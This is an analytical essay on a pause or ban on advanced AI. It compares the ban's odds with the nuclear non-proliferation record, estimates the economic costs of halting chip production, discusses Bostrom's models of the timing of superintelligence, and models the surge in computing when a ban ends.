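A permanent ban on advanced AI would fail with even one violator, whereas the NPT can reasonably be called a success in a world with nine nuclear states. The next table applies the stricter standard to the nuclear record, using the same survival formula as before. The first row counts all four countries that have built bombs since 1970, and the second counts only North Korea, the one country that joined the treaty and later built a bomb.

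| Failures in 56 years | Yearly rate | No failure in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all countries | 7.1% | 48% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| One, treaty members | 1.8% | 84% | 58% | 16% |

These figures are very rough because there are so few cases. If Iran built a bomb, the second row's chance of lasting 30 years would fall from 58% to 34%. An AI ban might hold better at first, because fewer countries could break it, but worse later, as training became cheaper.

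The nuclear treaty could also survive its failures. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, the other members stayed in the treaty, and more than 180 countries still had no nuclear weapons. A ban on advanced AI would fail with the first violation if the violator lost control of its AI or published it for anyone to copy.

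## What a halt would cost

Governments are more likely to keep to a ban that does them little harm, and the harm depends heavily on which chips they stop making. Stopping production of only the chips that can train new models would preserve most of what AI does now. Stopping production of all advanced chips would also gradually degrade phones, computers and networks. Either halt would postpone the wealth and cures that advanced AI might bring, which could be worth far more than the chip industry.

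### The money at stake

Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) reports that worldwide chip sales were $796 billion in 2025, and that the industry's statistics body expects $1.8 trillion in 2026 and $2.6 trillion in 2027. Memory accounts for almost four-fifths of the 2026 increase. Higher prices explain part of that, so the number of chips has probably grown much less than sales.

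NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* estimates Nvidia's revenue at about $410 billion for the year to January 2027, up from $27 billion four years earlier. Much of that money comes from a few companies that build data centres. *After the AI Crash* (2026) forecasts that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle will spend about $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, and reports that more than 3,000 American data centres are planned or under construction.

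The next table gives a rough cost for each of the three kinds of halt, based on 2026 sales. The first row assumes that half of Nvidia's sales serve research and training, as half of OpenAI's computing did in 2025. The last row counts all memory and logic chips, including some older kinds that a halt would spare.

| What stops | Chip sales lost each year | What people lose first |
|---|---|---|
| Training-capable chips | About $200 billion | Better models |
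| All AI chips | Over $400 billion | Better models, and capacity for more users |
| All advanced chips | Up to $1.5 trillion | New phones, computers and servers as well |

A halt would cost more than the price of the lost chips, because a product that lacks one chip may be impossible to sell. Even at $1.5 trillion, the chips would be worth only a little over 1% of world output.

### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

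When the pandemic began, carmakers cancelled orders for chips. Demand for cars recovered sooner than they expected, and by then electronics companies had taken much of the chip factories' capacity. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would cause carmakers to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles and lose $210 billion in revenue that year.

If each of those vehicles needed $600 worth of chips, the missing chips were worth about $4.6 billion, and each dollar of missing chips held up about $45 of car sales. The true ratio was probably higher, because many unfinished cars lacked only a few cheap parts. The shortage occurred even though worldwide chip sales rose by about a quarter in 2021. Chip factories were producing more than ever, but not enough of the chips that carmakers needed.

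Some of the lost sales were only delayed, and carmakers made up part of the revenue by charging buyers more. Used-car prices in America also rose, by 37% in 2021.

Applying the same ratio to $1.5 trillion of chips would give a loss of $67 trillion, more than half of world output, which is not believable. Companies with several years' warning would redesign their products. Also, the chips carmakers ran out of were mostly older ones, which even the strictest halt considered here would allow. The shortage is strong evidence that a sudden halt would be very disruptive, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a gradual one.

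### How equipment would wear out

If factories stopped making advanced chips, existing equipment would keep working at first. Chips often last for decades, but batteries, fans and storage wear out sooner, and repairers would run out of spare parts. The table assumes the equipment now in use is evenly spread in age and nobody can replace it. The working lives are guesses that allow for more repairs than usual.

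| Equipment | Working life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 6 years | 17% | None |
| Laptops and servers | 8 years | 38% | None |
| Mobile network equipment | 12 years | 58% | 17% |
| Hospital scanners | 15 years | 67% | 33% |
| Cars | 20 years | 75% | 50% |

Manufacturers would redesign some of this equipment to use older chips. In 2013 people bought about a billion smartphones, and the best had 28 nm processors. If a halt allowed such chips, consumer electronics might return to roughly the standard of 2013. Cars and hospital scanners would be affected less than phones because most of their chips are older kinds, though the computers that process scans and assist drivers often use newer ones.

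The changeover would be the hardest part. Regulators have to approve changes to medical equipment and cars, which can take years, and modern software would run badly on slower processors. Everyone would also want older chips at once, and the kind of factory that makes them could not keep up with demand in 2021. Hospitals and phone networks would need priority, and poorer countries would probably wait longest.

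Unlike a halt to all chipmaking, a halt to AI chips alone would make memory for phones and computers cheaper, because AI data centres now compete for the same supply.

### Keeping the AI that already exists

Share price movements on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, suggested that one would hurt chip companies more than their largest customers. Reporter.gr's *Ακάθεκτο το «τρένο» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στη Wall Street* reports that an index of chip companies fell 5.9% that day, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each rose more than 2%. Investors apparently thought that chip buyers would stay very profitable even if they bought fewer chips. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) likewise expected a pause in developing new models to slow AI companies' growth only slightly, because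 they could keep selling current ones. But few people expected a real pause, so one day's prices are weak evidence about the effects of a ten-year ban.

The main economic attraction of the hardwired pause is that factories would keep making inference-only chips, so more people could use today's AI every year. Businesses have hardly begun to reorganise around it. The models would slowly go out of date, but they could still read new documents. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn in Mint that the companies with approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them, since no new competitor could train a rival.

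The hardwired pause would at first cost as much as ending AI chip production altogether if factories stopped making the old chips before the inference-only ones were ready.

Under a lasting halt to all AI chip production, today's AI services would slowly shrink as existing chips failed. At a failure rate of 9% a year, half the chips would be gone in a little over seven years. More efficient software could make up for some of the loss, but the price of using AI would probably rise.

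### What would happen to the economy and stock markets

NDTV cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that AI-related investment accounted for half of the United States' roughly 2% growth over the past year. This figure excludes the benefits of using AI. If the investment stopped growing, its contribution to growth would disappear, and a sharp fall could cause a recession. Four companies are expected to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, equal to about 3% of American output, although part of the money goes abroad.

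Shareholders have even more at stake. Twenty companies, most of them tied to AI, produced nearly three-quarters of the 93% rise in the S&P 500 index of large American companies between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and September 2026. These companies' gains made up about 36% of the index's value.

One investor modelled a two-year pause starting in 2028. In his central case, the S&P 500 falls 28% at once and is still down 18% a year later, while chip companies initially lose 56%. Changing one assumption at a time puts the initial fall in the S&P 500 between about 22% and 32%. A reader objected that the stock market is not the economy, because money and workers that leave AI move to the next best use. That is a good point about the long run, but some people would lose jobs or savings in the meantime, and a government might end the pause to win their votes.

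### Wealth that advanced AI might create

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to output. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise American output by about 1% over ten years. In 2023 Goldman Sachs had forecast 7% for the world. Also in 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that growth of 30% a year was plausible once AI could do most human work.

The table shows what the world would lose during a ten-year delay if each forecast were right. The calculations use current world output of $120 trillion and baseline growth of 3% a year, and they apply Acemoglu's estimate for the United States to the whole world.

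| Forecast | Output after ten years, compared with no AI | Total lost over the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1% higher | $8 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% higher | $57 trillion |
| Growth of 30% a year | 10 times as high | $5,200 trillion |

The first two forecasts describe AI much like that of 2023 and 2024, so a ban that left existing models in use would preserve most of the gains they predict. The third describes the kind of AI that a ban is meant to prevent. That forecast might never come true even without a ban, because factories take time to build and people may insist on humans for some work. Whether a ban would be cheap or extremely expensive depends on whether it does.

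Extra wealth alone justifies less risk than these sums suggest, since ten times the income does not make most people ten times better off. Longer lives could justify much more risk, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 620 million in ten years, and advanced AI might speed up the search for cures.

### Bostrom's two answers on delay

Nick Bostrom has written about this choice from two different points of view. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he considered everyone who might ever live. If our local group of galaxy clusters could support 10^23 people at a time, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that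 lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The argument assumes that creating new happy people is as good as helping existing ones, that twice as many people is twice as good, and that people born in the distant future matter as much as people alive today. Matthew Barnett doubts these assumptions. He also doubts that a civilisation delayed for a million years would still have values we would recognise.

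Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately would therefore lengthen the average life as long as

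(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may still be better than building it immediately, because researchers could make it safer. Suppose the risk starts at *p* and falls by a constant percentage each year, equivalent to a continuous rate *r*. Bostrom's best delay, in years, is

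(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. The table shows some results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
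| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting usually achieves little. Bostrom expects the risk to fall fastest once researchers have the finished system to test, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before using the system widely. The old, the sick and the poor would generally do best with a shorter wait, because they have less time left or less to lose.

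He adds that the models do not by themselves support any policy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared on an online forum, where he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's support for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65. Another critic points out that cures for ageing might come without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would greatly strengthen the case for waiting, perhaps for 50 years, but does not estimate how likely such cures are.

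His formula also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which means 22% of people would die within ten years. The real figure is about 7.5%, because most people have decades left to live.

### How much safety would justify ten years

A simpler calculation can use the real death rate. Suppose that ten years of waiting costs the lives of 7.5% of people now alive, that advanced AI could have saved a share *s* of them, and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. If every life counts equally, the delay saves lives on balance when the risk of catastrophe falls by more than

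(1 − starting risk) × *s* × 0.075 ÷ 0.925.

| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.3 points | 6.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Half | 3.6 points | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| A tenth | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

For example, if AI could prevent half of all deaths and the risk is now 20%, ten years of safety research would have to bring the risk below 16.8% to justify the wait. If AI could prevent every death and the risk is now 5%, no amount of research would justify it.

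Slow medical trials make little difference here. If cures arrive 15 years after advanced AI, a ten-year delay means losing the people who die between 15 and 25 years from now instead of those who die in the next ten. The number of years each person gains matters more. People who die of disease are mostly old, so if a cure gave each of them ten more years, while a catastrophe took 40 from the average person, the reductions in catastrophe risk needed to justify a delay would be about a quarter as large.

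Counting future generations usually makes delay look much better, but not always. The next table keeps the starting risk at 20% and measures only humanity's chance of a long future. The figures for the yearly danger and the chance of a permanent ban are invented.

| Other dangers | Fall in AI risk needed to justify ten years |
|---|---|
| None | About a millionth of a point |
| A 0.1% chance each year of extinction from something AI would have prevented | 0.8 points |
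| The same, plus a 5% chance that the ban never ends | 5.1 points |

The first row follows from "Astronomical Waste", since ten years is a millionth of ten million years. The second row reflects the trade-off in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), where waiting stops being worthwhile once other dangers accumulate faster than AI becomes safer. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

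The last row assumes that people need advanced AI for a long future, which is far from certain. If they do, someone who cares about future generations should worry much more about a ban becoming permanent than about the ten years. A dictatorship set up to enforce the ban would be a similar danger. Bostrom describes how a temporary ban could last without anyone intending it. If healthy middle-aged leaders always have good personal reasons to wait another few decades, each generation may postpone the decision again.

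### The jump when a ban ends

A ban can also make AI more dangerous later if chips and ideas accumulate while nobody is allowed to use them. When the ban ends, developers could suddenly train far more powerful models, and society would have had no chance to get used to the less powerful models in between.

The table shows estimates of how much developers' effective computing power would grow over ten years. The estimates assume that 9% of chips fail each year and that factories, if they keep running, add chips equal to two-thirds of the original stock every year. They also assume that research, where it continues, makes training 1.4 times as efficient each year, which is much slower than the recent rate.

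| During the ban | Chips, compared with the start | Gain from algorithms | Effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and research continue | 4.9 times | 29-fold | 140 times |
| Only research continues | 0.4 times | 29-fold | 11 times |
| Neither continues | 0.4 times | None | 0.4 times |

Before the ban, training runs grew about fivefold a year and algorithms improved at least threefold, for a combined gain of about 15-fold a year. A 140-fold jump when the ban ends would therefore be a little less than two years of ordinary progress at once. The ban would still have delayed AI by most of the ten years.

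A jump like this may be unusual in the history of technology. A reader of AI Impacts suggested that most technologies are limited by research, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be limited by computing, which could keep getting cheaper.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that catching up quickly after a pause need not increase the risk. In its model, a company runs some risk every month that it holds a dangerous system, and more risk with each step to a stronger one. A 12-month pause at the start lets computing power accumulate, so the company later spends less time at the dangerous levels. In the model, this raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 19%. A pause that begins after the thirteenth month does more harm than good, because the company already holds a risky system while it waits. The result assumes that taking a step twice as fast makes each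 month only twice as dangerous. If faster steps add more danger than that, as people who fear a sudden jump believe, even an early pause could increase the risk.

A growing stock of chips could also end the ban early. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two rival countries and finds that the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six during a two-year pause. After about 19 months, that time is too short for the agreement to still be safe to keep.

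Governments could prevent most of the jump by halting chip production as well as training, and they could release the remaining chips in stages when the ban ended. Restricting research would help too, but secret discoveries would still accumulate. Barnett thinks the prospect of a jump might make governments afraid to lift the ban, and the jump would grow as they waited.
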